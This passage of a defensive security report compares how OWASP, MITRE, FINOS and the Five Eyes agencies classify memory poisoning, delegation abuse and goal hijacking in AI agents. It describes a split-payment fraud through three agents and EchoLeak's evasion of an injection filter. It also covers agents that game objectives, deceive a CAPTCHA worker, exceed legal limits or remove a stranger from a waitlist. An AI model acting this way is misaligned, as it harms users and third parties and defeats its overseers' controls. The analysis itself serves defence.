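| Documents the agent retrieves | Mostly left to the list for language models | ASI06 | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, if a tool fetches them |
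| Configuration and identity files | Mostly under T17, supply chain | ASI06, on its co-lead's reading | Modify AI Agent Configuration, or the general context-poisoning technique |

OWASP recommends peer review and version control for prompts and "memory definitions", and digital signatures for prompt templates. It lists these controls (last row) in Playbook 3, which covers tools and supply chains, so a team that uses the taxonomy as a checklist and reads only the playbook on memory would miss them.

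FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, is more explicit than the other catalogues that attackers can poison memory by attacking the storage directly. Its entry *Agent memory and state poisoning* covers this route as well as instructions that reach memory through the agent. A filter on messages can't catch a direct edit to the database, because the attacker never sends the agent a message, but a continuity check could.

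Microsoft's taxonomy pairs memory poisoning with a group of controls for hardening memory. MAESTRO covers it across several layers, and the Five Eyes guidance has no heading for it. OWASP's playbook describes memory controls in more detail than the Five Eyes guidance does.

### Injection, training data and accidents

OWASP and MITRE both treat prompt injection as a way to poison memory. The injected message carries the attacker's instruction, and the poisoning is what remains in memory afterwards. Microsoft therefore lists the marketing buttons under two ATLAS techniques, prompt injection and context poisoning.

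Deleting the original message and starting a new session can distinguish memory poisoning from prompt injection. If the agent still behaves wrongly, its memory has been poisoned; otherwise, the attack was only an injection. MITRE's Thread sub-technique is hard to classify with this test because the harmful message is itself the stored state, so deleting it would end the attack. The difference between a poisoned thread and an injection that stays in the conversation is probably one of emphasis.

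Memory poisoning is easier to distinguish from training-data poisoning, which alters a model before deployment and may affect every user of that model. OWASP calls training-data poisoning static and contrasts it with T1, in which an attacker corrupts the memory of an agent in use. Retrieval stores are harder to classify because an attacker can change them at any time, as with memory. OWASP says its separate entry on vector databases is also relevant to T1, since these databases often hold an agent's long-term memories.

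The entries also differ on whether memory poisoning requires an attacker. MITRE's definitions always begin with an adversary. OWASP defines T1 as the exploitation of memory, and all four of its scenarios involve an attacker. However, OWASP's Playbook 2 also addresses misinformation and drift, which can arise by accident. FINOS refers to repeated exposure corrupting learned behaviour, without specifying that anyone intends it.

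### How far operating-system defences go

Memory files pose an unusual security problem because the agent must be able to write to them. A company can block an agent's access to the payroll database, but an agent that can't update its own memory is much less useful. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how much an operating system can do to protect these files.

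A self-hosted agent runs on the user's machine and keeps its state in ordinary files. Chen and colleagues use the term self-state for any stored resource that can influence the agent's later decisions, and divide it into instructions, memory and configuration. In their test agent, the instructions include a file that defines the agent's persona and another that describes its user, and the configuration includes a schedule of automatic tasks.

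In the researchers' threat model, the attacker has no direct access to the machine and can only put content where the agent will read it, such as a web page or an email. They assume this content has already taken control of the agent and study what can happen next. The compromised agent acts under its own account with its normal permissions. The operating system, monitoring tools and protected backups run under other accounts that the agent can't alter.

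Let *a* be a write that the attacker caused and ℓ a legitimate update to the same file. Let π(*x*) be the information that a defence receives about an operation *x*, such as the account, the file, the type of operation and the change in size. The problem arises when

π(*a*) = π(ℓ).

A defence that uses only this information must then treat both writes the same way. For example, an AI travel agent might add a note to its memory saying that a customer prefers aisle seats, and another of the same length saying that chartered flights are free. The same program writes both to the same file. To tell them apart, a defence has to read the notes or know something about the task. Chen and colleagues do not claim that every attack matches a legitimate update in this way, or that an operating system could never inspect content.

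The researchers sorted attacks by target, method and size. An attack could modify a file, add to it, delete it or make it unreadable. The smallest edits changed at most four bytes, enough to flip a digit or a true-or-false setting. The researchers ran 55 attacks on a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. In 35, a poisoned message, file or tool result led the model to make a lasting change to its own state. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the operation directly under the agent's account. They measured false alarms on 60 normal runs across coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance.

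Simple protections did not prevent tampering. When the researchers made the main memory file read-only, the agent could still delete or replace it because it controlled the folder. Making the administrator the file's owner did not prevent this either. Three stronger mechanisms (a flag that makes a file unchangeable, and the Linux access controls AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six kinds of tampering in the test, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

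Detection involved a similar trade-off.

| Detector | What it looks at | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Files before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Rules about changes to state files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | A graph of which processes touched which files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
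| Statistical model for each type of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Size, timing and related features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

The denominators differ because some detectors could not be applied to every run. The last two apply only to the 23 attacks that wrote to a file and measurably changed its size. With only three false alarms, the decision tree looks better than it is, because it flagged only 15 of the 55 attacks overall.

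AIDE's result is the most useful for judging the catalogues' controls. Of the 60 normal runs, 32 changed the agent's state, and AIDE flagged all 32. It detects change reliably but can't tell whether anyone authorised it. It therefore resembles a continuity check without the protected record of authorised writes. Adding such a record might remove many of the false alarms, but a person or program would then have to authorise each update. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest either a trusted program that handles all updates or a separate phase in which the agent may make them.

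Tracing a write to its origin did not separate attacks from normal work in a comparison of 21 successful attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the system could identify the changed file and trace the write to the agent. That is good evidence for an investigation, but the agent made the changes in both the attacks and the clean runs. In eight of the attacks, the malicious text had arrived in a user's message or over the network, so there was no source file to trace.

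Recovery worked better. When the compromised agent tried to destroy the backups, only those under a separate account survived, and the researchers restored the original files in all eight types of attack they tried. Restoring an old copy also discards legitimate changes made since. The median session changed one state file, but the averages ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files per session depending on the type of work.

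These results come from one agent and from general-purpose tools that do not consider what a memory means, so they are weak evidence against a filter that reads the text. A more important limit here is that each attack took place at a single point in an otherwise normal session. Chen and colleagues describe a "slow-drip" attack made of many small writes over a long period, but they did not test it. That attack is the closest to the travel agent case, and a record of earlier writes would probably be most useful against it.

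### How much of Playbook 2 uses history

OWASP's Playbook 2, which covers both T1 and T5, makes nineteen distinct recommendations. By a rough count, ten of them call for keeping or consulting a record that outlasts a session. Azarafrooz's claim that guardrails are memoryless therefore poorly describes what OWASP recommends for memory, though it may be true of what companies have installed.

The table sorts most of the playbook's recommendations by the scale of controls. Some could go in more than one row, depending on how a developer builds them.

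| Kind of control | Examples from Playbook 2 |
|---|---|
| Stateless check | Scan a proposed memory for suspicious content; allow long-term entries only from trusted sources |
| Session check | Let the agent retrieve only memories that are relevant to its current task |
| History check | Flag memory that changes unusually often; search logs for anomalies; compare new knowledge with established facts; re-check old entries for drift |
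| Continuity check | None stated outright; cryptographic validation of long-term data comes closest |
| State-limiting control | Isolate sessions; limit how long memories last |
| No verdict, but keeps or restores a record | Access logs, source attribution, lineage, version control, snapshots, rollback |

The last row weakens the case for calling the playbook history-aware. A log of past writes protects an agent only if something checks it before the agent acts. OWASP recommends tracking lineage, the history of how a piece of knowledge changed, so that investigators can trace misinformation later. Version control lets a team audit a change and undo it. Both help after an attack, but neither would stop the travel agent from booking the first free flight.

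The controls that could stop a bad write tend to use less history than those applied afterwards. OWASP asks for a scan of the new entry, a check on its source, validation by other agents or an outside party, and a comparison with trusted information. A developer could build all of these to judge one entry at a time. The recommendations to look for patterns over time are mostly in the reactive and detective steps, which deal with memories already stored.

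Checking each memory entry on its own is sometimes enough. If the travel agent compared each remembered price with the airline's current price list, it could reject the false one without knowing how often anyone had repeated it. A history check might catch the repetition, but it could also flag a regular customer who books the same flight every week. However, comparing prices requires a reliable price list, and many memories have no outside reference to check against, such as whether a user prefers short answers or trusts a particular supplier.

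The playbook has relatively little on retrieval, the last chance to stop a poisoned memory before it affects a decision. OWASP recommends limiting retrieval to memories relevant to the task and keeping low-trust material out of decisions. The relevance limit would not help against the false price, which is relevant to every booking. PointGuard AI also suggests giving unverified entries less weight over time and having a person review high-risk memories when the agent recalls them. The vendor sells products for this problem, so it has a commercial interest in these recommendations.

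OWASP has also backed an open-source tool, described in Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, that sits between an agent and its memory and screens every read and write. It looks for signs of prompt injection, leaks of secrets or personal data, unusual sizes and changes to protected entries. A policy file then determines whether the tool allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the item. These checks are mostly stateless, and a size check would be unlikely to catch a four-byte edit.

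The tool does include a limited continuity check. It stores a hash (a short code calculated from the data) for each entry that should never change, and raises an alert if the entry no longer matches. The check would catch someone who edits a fixed rule directly in the database. It can't protect an entry that the agent is supposed to update, such as the travel agent's price notes, because legitimate changes would alter the hash too.

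MITRE has a separate catalogue of defences called D3FEND, which connects attack techniques to countermeasures through the digital objects they affect. Its page on MITRE's Memory sub-technique defines the attack clearly but lists no such objects yet, so it doesn't connect the attack to any countermeasure.

### What Playbook 2 leaves open

OWASP repeatedly refers to trusted sources and validated states without explaining how a team should decide what to trust. In the MemoryTrap case, the developer approved the installation, so a team that trusted anything a user had approved would have accepted the payload. Trusting only text the user typed would be safer, but it would rule out many useful memories that come from documents and tools.

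Comparing new knowledge with established facts has a similar weakness, since it favours whatever entered the store first. If an attacker plants a false refund policy before anyone adds the real one, the check may reject the real policy. Validation by several agents helps only if they have independent information. Agents that all read the same poisoned memory will probably agree with one another.

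OWASP's playbook recommends "AI-generated memory snapshots" for rollback but doesn't specify which system should make them or where to keep them. If the agent makes its own snapshots, an attacker who controls the agent can alter or delete them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, backups survived only under an account that the agent couldn't reach. OWASP asks teams to verify the integrity of memory access logs, and it recommends tamper-proof audit trails in Playbook 1, but it doesn't extend either recommendation to the snapshots.

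Source attribution needs more detail as well. If the log records only that the agent wrote an entry, legitimate and poisoned memories will look the same in it. To be useful against injection, the log would have to record which document, message or tool result the content came from. The agent may have combined several sources in one sentence, and a compromised agent could misreport them, so another part of the system would have to track them.

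Rollback is the least developed part of the catalogues' guidance on memory poisoning. OWASP says to restore an earlier validated state when monitoring detects an anomaly, but it gives no threshold and doesn't say whether a person must approve. In Chen and colleagues' test, rolling back automatically on every AIDE alert would have undone legitimate updates in more than half of the normal runs. Agent Memory Guard leaves the decision to an operator, who can judge each case but may take hours to notice the alert.

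The operator also has to choose which version to restore. A recent snapshot may already contain the false memory, but restoring an older one discards more of the agent's legitimate work. The choice is hardest when the poisoning was gradual. The travel agent learned its false price through repetition, so there may be no single write that separates good versions from bad ones, and last week's copy may contain an early form of the mistake.

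## How do the catalogues treat delegation abuse?

Authority is also a kind of stored state. An agent that pays an invoice relies on a permission someone granted earlier, perhaps for a different task. Whether the payment counts as delegation abuse can depend on who granted the permission, what it was for, and what other agents have already done with it.

### How authority passes from user to agent

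Delegation often begins when a user connects an agent to a service such as email. The service issues a token, a digital key that the agent presents with each request. The agent may then hand part of the work to a sub-agent, along with the same token or one with fewer permissions.

Auth0, which sells identity software, gives the example of a finance executive who wants an agent to check today's meetings. If the agent's permissions are too broad, it can also read all the executive's emails, change the calendar and open every document in online storage. Limiting the agent to a few tools doesn't solve this, because a single tool may hold a token with far more access than the task needs.

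Giving an agent broad permissions makes the confused deputy problem worse. In OWASP's example, an agent has permission to run database queries that its user doesn't. If the agent doesn't check the user's rights, an attacker can get it to run those queries. The problem is older than AI agents. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Amazon's cloud division has documented it for years, and two researchers have shown that even companies that build cloud security tools can become confused deputies.

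The usual remedy is to limit the rights at the end of a chain to those that everyone along it holds. Let R₀ be the user's rights and R₁ to Rₙ the rights of each agent in turn. The rights E that the last agent may use for this user should satisfy

E ⊆ R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Suppose a clerk is allowed to read invoices and propose payments. The clerk's assistant agent is allowed to do both and also read contracts, and it passes work to a payment agent that is allowed to propose and approve payments. Proposing payments is the only permission all three share, so the payment agent shouldn't approve anything on the clerk's behalf. If it checks only its own permissions, the clerk, or anyone who plants an instruction in the clerk's mailbox, can get an approval that the clerk had no authority to give. Delegated permissions should often be narrower still, since most tasks don't need every permission the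 parties share.

Some exceptions are legitimate. A company may want an agent to reset passwords for staff who can't edit the password database themselves. OWASP allows for such cases by advising companies to stop agents from delegating privileges to one another except in workflows the company has defined and authorised in advance.

The intersection rule also depends on requests travelling down the chain, which they don't always do. Okta, another identity company, describes a vulnerability from November 2025 called Agent Session Smuggling, in which a sub-agent hides an instruction to trade stock in a routine response and the parent agent executes it. Narrowing the sub-agent's rights would not have prevented the trade, because the parent used its own rights. To prevent it, the parent would have had to treat the response as a request from a party with fewer rights.

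### Where OWASP puts it

OWASP's older taxonomy splits delegation abuse mainly among four threats, and its Top 10 for agents splits it between two. No OWASP entry is named "delegation abuse".

T3, Privilege Compromise, covers mismanaged roles and inherited permissions. In one scenario, an agent has access to several corporate systems, and an attacker uses it to move from human-resources data to financial data. In another, an attacker creates a new agent that inherits legitimate credentials.

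T9, Identity Spoofing and Impersonation, concerns who is acting. An attacker who steals an agent's long-lived token can call services directly, so filtering the agent's conversations won't detect the attack. But in another T9 scenario, injected text causes an agent to send malicious emails in its user's name. The attacker hasn't stolen an identity, so this looks more like a confused deputy than spoofing.

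T14, Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems, is the only one of the four whose definition starts with delegation between agents. It includes the back-and-forth request between two agents, which OWASP calls a delegation loop. It also includes approval forgery, where a fraudster exploits inconsistencies between agents' identity checks to get approval for an identity that a full check would reject. T14 also covers flooding agents with tasks, although this doesn't require any misuse of authority.

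T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, covers weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. In one scenario, a malicious agent exploits missing validation to approve a data deletion the user did not intend. The protocol then treats the deletion as authorised, although the user never delegated that authority.

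In the Top 10, most delegation abuse falls under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. Descriptions differ on whether ASI03 requires an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak inherited access, while the training company SecureFlag describes an attacker who exploits trust and delegation. ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, covers messages without proper authentication or protection. A false instruction therefore belongs under ASI07 if an attacker forged the message, and under ASI03 if a genuine but less privileged agent sent it. The delegation loop can work entirely through genuine messages, so encrypting and signing them wouldn't stop it.

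| Form of abuse | OWASP taxonomy 1.1 | Top 10 for agents | Five Eyes guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent inherits or keeps excessive rights | T3 | ASI03 | Privilege; design and configuration for cached permissions |
| An attacker uses an agent's identity | T9 | ASI03 | Privilege |
| Agents wrongly rely on each other's approval | T14 | ASI03 | Privilege, with some effects under structure |
| An attacker forges a message or skips a consent step | T16 | ASI07 | Structure, under communication |
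| Several agents each approve part of a transaction | T13 | ASI10 is the closest | No direct entry; accountability covers the difficulty of tracing it |

The division affects which controls a reader finds. OWASP's controls for T3 and T9 are in Playbook 4, on authentication, identity and privileges. Those for T14 are in Playbook 6, on communication between agents, so a team that reads only the identity playbook will miss the advice on the delegation loop. A summary table assigns T16 to Playbooks 3 and 4, but neither playbook lists T16 among its threats. Both contain advice on MCP, so the mismatch is probably an editing slip from when T16 was added.

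### Privileges that outlast their purpose

ASI03 also covers cases where an agent keeps a privilege after the task that required it has ended, or acts on a permission that has changed since the last check.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes the first problem as agents caching credentials or session data that are then misused in later sessions. The security company Snyk gives an example with two agents, OpsBot and DataVizBot. OpsBot patches cloud infrastructure and keeps the credentials in memory for convenience. A user named Jake later sends a request to DataVizBot, which forwards it to OpsBot. OpsBot accepts the request because it came from another agent, and Jake gains access to the credentials.

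Clearing OpsBot's memory after the patching task is a state-limiting control, because it would have removed the credentials. A stateless check could also have stopped Jake if each forwarded request had carried his identity and OpsBot had checked his rights. A check that received only DataVizBot's identity would have let the request through. Stateless checks therefore depend heavily on what the request contains.

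Security engineers call the second problem a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If a system checks a permission at 9 a.m. and the agent uses it at noon, the permission may have changed in between. SecureFlag calls this authorization drift when it happens partway through a workflow, such as when a contractor starts a long task and leaves the company before the agent finishes. The support agent in the Five Eyes agencies' example has the same weakness because it caches its permissions at start-up.

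Checking the permission again at noon would fix the contractor case, and the second check needs no record of the first. However, an agent that loses its permission partway through a task may leave a new account created but its limits not yet set. Developers need a safe way to stop or reverse the task as well as a second check.

*Mind the Gap* studies a related weakness in which an agent checks something outside itself, such as a file or a response from another service, and an attacker changes it before the agent uses it. It tests this on 66 realistic tasks and reports that automated detection reached at most 25 per cent accuracy. This suggests that the gap between check and use is hard to spot in an agent's workflow, but it provides little evidence about permissions. That is because a policy service can usually report a user's current permissions on request, while an arbitrary file may not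 be monitored for changes.

### Privilege and accountability in the government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use some of OWASP's terms differently. OWASP uses "privilege compromise" for cases where attackers exploit weak permission management. The agencies use it whenever an agent gains more access than its function requires, so a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings counts even if nobody has misused it. Two audits of the same company could therefore agree on the facts but report very different numbers of compromises, depending on which definition each used.

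The agencies describe how the harm from one excessive permission can spread. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can also affect A and other agents. The agencies also warn about keys that never change or that several agents share. When agents share a key, a service can't tell which of them made a request, so it can't apply separate permissions to each agent, and investigators can't use the key to tell which one acted.

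The agencies' accountability category covers the difficulty of tracing errors after they occur. Agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents and follow long delegation chains that operators can't always observe. In the agencies' scenario, several agents work together on a task such as approving payments, and the result is wrong. Each agent made a limited decision and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to establish which decision caused the error.

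Privilege and accountability are closely connected, because the record that explains a bad payment afterwards could have helped to block it beforehand. The guidance mostly treats the two separately. It recommends a central policy decision point, a service that decides whether each request may go ahead, and also recommends unified logs of all interactions between agents. The agencies don't say that the decision point should consult those logs.

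The agencies' most specific advice on delegation is easy to overlook in a list about third-party components. They would prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain is a record of who gave authority to whom. The agencies probably want approval, expiry and a record together, but the wording could be read literally as permitting unapproved delegation that has a timer and a record. A developer who turned the sentence into a rule would have to choose between these readings.

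The agencies also recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, and say this ensures non-repudiation (proof that a party sent a message, so that it can't later deny sending it). That claim is too strong, because the two ends encrypt their messages with shared keys, so neither can use the encrypted traffic to prove to an outsider which of them wrote a given message. Signing each command, which the agencies recommend elsewhere in the guidance, would provide better evidence.

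### A payment split into three

In one OWASP scenario, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with lower privileges. Each approval is valid, but because the approvals are fragmented across agents, the transaction bypasses manual verification. OWASP classifies this as T13, Rogue Agents, but the attack consists of misusing the other agents' authority.

In an invented example, a company requires a person to review any payment above 5,000. Three agents may each approve payments up to that amount. An attacker wants to send 12,000 to one account, so a rogue agent splits the payment into three parts of 4,000 and sends one to each agent for approval.

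For each payment aᵢ, the approving agent checks whether

aᵢ ≤ 5,000.

All three payments pass because each agent has a genuine identity, a valid token and the authority to approve 4,000. Suppose the company also keeps a running total of payments to the same account and holds any payment that would take the total above 5,000.

| Payment | Limit on each payment | Running total for each agent | Running total for the receiving account |
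|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 through agent A | Pass | 4,000: pass | 4,000: pass |
| 4,000 through agent B | Pass | 4,000: pass | Would reach 8,000: hold |
| 4,000 through agent C | Pass | 4,000: pass | Would reach 8,000: hold |

Checking the account's total stops the second and third payments, though the attacker still gets 4,000. Checking each agent's total separately stops none of the payments, even though this also uses history. The company needs a record that covers all three agents and links the payments.

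Lowering the limit on each payment wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker could split the money into more parts. A running total would trigger a review when a supplier has three genuine invoices, and an attacker with three bank accounts could avoid a total kept by account. If the three agents check the total at the same moment, each may read zero and approve its part, so the system has to check and update the total in one indivisible step.

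OWASP's playbooks don't explicitly recommend keeping a running total of payments. Playbook 3 recommends that teams track cumulative consumption across several agents, but only of computing resources. It also recommends explicit user approval whenever an agent uses a tool for a financial function, so a person would have to approve all three payments. This could well stop the fraud, but it would remove most of the benefit of letting agents approve small payments, and a reviewer who received the requests hours apart might not connect them.

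The same playbook advises teams to detect chains of commands that circumvent security policies, and Playbook 6 advises them to look for abnormal delegation of tasks. A developer could follow either recommendation by keeping a running total of the payments, but neither requires it.

### Which controls use history

Most of the recommended controls on identity and permission judge the current request.

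| Control | Kind | Effect on the split payment |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and role-based permissions | Stateless check | None, because 4,000 is within each agent's role |
| Mutual authentication | Mostly a stateless check | None, because every agent is genuine |
| Authorisation decision for each action | Usually a stateless check | Limits each part to 5,000 |
| Expiring credentials | State-limiting control | None if the payments finish before the credentials expire |
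| Comparison with an agent's past behaviour | History check | Probably none if each agent often approves such amounts |
| Flag for a denied action that another agent later approves | History check | Useful only if an agent first refused the payment |
| Running total across agents | History check | Holds the second and third parts |

Least-privilege rules can check many details of a request without taking earlier requests into account. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets companies restrict an agent's actions by region, resource label, time of day and network. An agent that makes three payments instead of one can still meet all four conditions.

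Mutual authentication needs a small amount of memory to stop replayed messages. An attacker who copies a signed approval can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. The receiver has to remember which messages it has accepted, or reject any that are too old. The agencies ask for freshness checks, but a fresh message can still contain a request that should never have been approved.

By a rough count, seven of the nineteen recommendations in OWASP's Playbook 4 need a record of earlier behaviour, such as comparing authentication attempts with past access logs. Two more might, depending on how a developer defines an "unexpected" role change or an agent's "normal" scope. All nine are in the reactive and detective steps. The proactive step consists of identity checks, permissions and expiring credentials.

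Most of these history checks compare one agent or user with its own past, so they are better suited to detecting a stolen identity than a split payment. Even for stolen identities, the agencies caution that detection models learn normal behaviour, and an attacker acting under a trusted identity may not depart from it until late in the attack. The main exception to these single-history checks in Playbook 4 is a recommendation to flag cascading or recursive tool use across agents, which OWASP says may indicate privilege escalation through a protocol.

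Playbook 6 has the control closest to the delegation loop. OWASP advises teams to detect actions that one agent denied and another later approved, and to flag repeated overrides. If an attacker asks agent A for administrator access, is refused, and then asks agent B, the second request may look ordinary by itself, but the earlier refusal makes it suspicious.

The flag misses loops in which no agent refuses the request because each assumes that another has already checked it. The system also has to recognise when two requests are for the same action. If A refuses a payment of 12,000 and B later approves 4,000 of it, a simple comparison of the amounts will find no match. A looser comparison would catch more split payments but also raise more false alarms, since people often correct a refused request and legitimately resubmit it.

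### The case for authorising each action

Despite these gaps, per-action authorisation is probably the best place for many companies to start, because the rule is simple and doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. The company can enforce it outside the model, so injected text that fools the agent doesn't change the rule. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* puts enforcement in the network and in the software around the agent, and uses the prompt only to express intent.

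Such decisions are also easy to audit. If the log contains the request and the policy version, an investigator can rerun the check and should get the same answer. To rerun a history check, the investigator needs the record exactly as it stood at the time, including the running total and perhaps the state of a behavioural model. If entries are missing, the investigator may never find out why the system allowed a payment.

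Per-action limits cap the damage from a single mistake. Without the limit of 5,000, the rogue agent could have sent all 12,000 in one payment, or much more. Adding a limit on the number of payments caps the total too. If three agents can each approve ten payments a day, the most an attacker can take in a day is

3 × 10 × 5,000 = 150,000.

The daily limit requires a counter for each agent, but the agents don't have to share any information. A large manufacturer might accept a loss of 150,000 to keep payments moving, while a small charity would want a lower cap or a shared total.

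The argument weakens when harm comes from a combination of actions and there is no useful cap on each one. Reading a customer's name, address or medical appointment may be harmless on its own, but an agent allowed to read each item can still combine them into a record that nobody meant it to disclose.

### Putting the delegation chain in the credential

A service can apply the intersection rule only if it knows the delegation chain. It can look the chain up in a central record or read it from the credential. If the chain is in the credential, each request carries evidence of where its authority came from, so a stateless check can use part of the history.

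*Agent Identity Security*, from the access-control company Permit.io, proposes an "identity envelope" that software creates at the start of a task. The sample envelope identifies the user who delegated the task, the customer account, the session, the task and its purpose. It also lists the permitted tools, the folder and account the agent may use, and an expiry time. Every action carries the envelope or a secure reference to it. An agent summarizing an invoice dispute could read the relevant folder, but the service would refuse its request for the payroll folder.

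Cloudflare proposes a similar credential that expires when the task ends. It also ties the credential to a secret key held in the software around the agent, so an attacker who steals only the credential can't use it. At each authorisation decision, the system records the agent, the task and the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for).

Both designs identify the origin of a request. In a longer chain, the credential also has to identify the agents in between, and each agent should be able to narrow the grant but not widen it. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, offer one way to do this. The service that issues the token attaches a code calculated with a secret key. An agent that passes the token on can add a restriction, such as "invoices only", and replace the code with a new one calculated from the old code and the restriction. The next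 agent receives only the new code and can't calculate the old one from it, so it can't remove the restriction. When the token comes back, the service repeats the calculation from its secret key and applies every restriction.

RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging tokens, allows a token to list the parties that acted earlier in a chain. Under the standard, however, services base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main claims, and treat earlier actors as information only. A company could follow the standard and have a good record of the chain for its auditors, while its services still ignored an untrusted agent in the middle of the chain.

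Passing the delegation chain along with the request would help in Snyk's example, since OpsBot could learn that the request began with Jake. It would do less against Agent Session Smuggling, where the parent agent accepts a hidden instruction from a sub-agent and makes a trade with its own credential. The chain would correctly show that the user had authorised the parent, but it would not show the sub-agent's influence.

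These credentials record who granted authority but not how much of it the agents have used. In the split payment, all three agents could present valid credentials, each with a complete chain and a limit of 5,000. Writing a total budget into the credential wouldn't be enough, because three agents with copies could each spend the whole budget unless a shared service tracked their combined spending.

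However, the credential can make that count more reliable. If all three payments carry the same task number, a central decision point can add them up by task, even when the money goes to three different accounts. The number has to come from a service the rogue agent can't control, or the agent could open a new task for each payment.

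## How do the catalogues treat goal manipulation?

An agent with valid credentials and narrow permissions can still do harm if it uses them for the wrong purpose. An attacker may replace the agent's goal with a single instruction, or shift it gradually in steps that each look reasonable. An agent may also pursue its user's request in a way the user never intended, with no attacker involved. The catalogues often put these cases under one heading, though a control that stops one can be useless against another.

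### Replaced, drifting and misread goals

Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* describes EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential emails, files and chat logs without any action by the user. The attacker's goal replaces the user's in one step. The whole instruction is in one email, so a check on that email alone could in principle find it, but the researchers who discovered EchoLeak got past Microsoft's injection filter by wording the email as if it were meant for a human reader.

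Pillar Security's *Goal Hijacking / Intent Manipulation* gives a slower example, in which a poisoned web page shifts an agent's understanding of its task over several turns until the agent wires money to the attacker. Security staff see only tool calls that look legitimate.

Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* adds a form of goal manipulation that could outlast a single conversation, in which a recurring trigger, such as a malicious calendar invite, shifts the agent's priorities slightly each time while the agent stays within its declared policies. Galileo also reports that a large software company wanted whole conversations scored because scoring one turn at a time missed the cumulative drift. Galileo and Pillar both sell products in this area, and neither gives a measured rate for such attacks.

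The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case with no attacker, in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets an objective as written but defeats its purpose. A filter for malicious instructions would not catch this because no message in the system is malicious.

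### Where the catalogues put each case

OWASP's T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, covers attacks that change an agent's goals. Its scenarios include gradual plan injection, hidden instructions in a tool's output, and an attack on how the agent learns that makes its decisions progressively worse. T6 also includes the "reflection loop trap", in which an attacker triggers endless self-analysis so that the agent can't act in time. This scenario looks more like resource overload (T4) because the agent's goal stays the same, and a check on the goal wouldn't detect it.

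OWASP defines T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, in two different ways in the same document. In the summary table, the threat arises without direct malicious input. A few pages later, it occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or an agent's tendency to bypass constraints. A team following the table would file an injected instruction to commit fraud under T6, while a team following the later text could file it under T7.

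The T7 scenarios mostly fit the table. In one, a trading agent ignores legal limits to meet a profit target. In another, an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out) and claims to have a vision impairment. The evidence for the scenarios is uneven. OWASP also includes a military drone that, in a simulation, "reportedly" treated an operator's abort command as an obstacle. The US Air Force colonel who told that story in 2023 soon said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment nobody had run.

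ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, always involves an attacker. The security vendor Indusface distinguishes it from two other entries in the Top 10, saying that an attacker redirects the goal in ASI01 and corrupts stored memory in ASI06, but that ASI10, Rogue Agents, involves no attacker.

Other descriptions of ASI10 cover both failures that an attacker starts and failures that arise without one. TechRepublic says it covers agents that are either compromised or misaligned, and LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a list of controls and tests based on the Top 10, names both workflow hijacking and goal drift among its causes. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes unauthorised behaviour that an attacker started and that continues after someone has removed the malicious source. It also includes an agent that, with no attacker involved, deletes backups because that is the most effective way to cut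 costs.

| Entry | Goal replaced at once | Goal moved by small steps | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| T7 | Under one of its two definitions | Not described | Yes |
| ASI01 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ASI10 | As a way an agent becomes compromised | Yes, as goal drift | Yes |
| Five Eyes behaviour risks | Yes, under malicious exploitation | Only in the advice on monitoring | Yes, under goal misalignment |

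The Five Eyes agencies separate attacks from accidents better than OWASP does, but the behaviour risks they describe don't include a slow attack on an agent's goal. Their guidance first mentions goal drift much later, in a list of things for operators to monitor.

### An assistant books a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had used a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and to remove another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a note that classified the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. According to the note, the assistant achieved what the user had requested, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and it couldn't reverse the removal.

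The assistant's goal was to get its user into a class. It did so, and the goal apparently never changed. Checking the goal before and after against a protected copy of the original would have shown no difference. The user had never told the assistant not to remove strangers from a waiting list, because few people would think to give that instruction.

In the note, the Australian Signals Directorate repeats the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class seems to qualify, so this advice probably would not have prevented the incident. The agency's more useful recommendation here is that a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly where the agent deals with third-party services or may affect other users.

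The gym could also have stopped both actions with two stateless checks, one rejecting bookings outside the permitted period and the other rejecting any attempt by one customer to change another's place on the list. Neither check depends on what the assistant did earlier or what its user wanted. The agency therefore tells organisations that run such services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

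### Ten small steps

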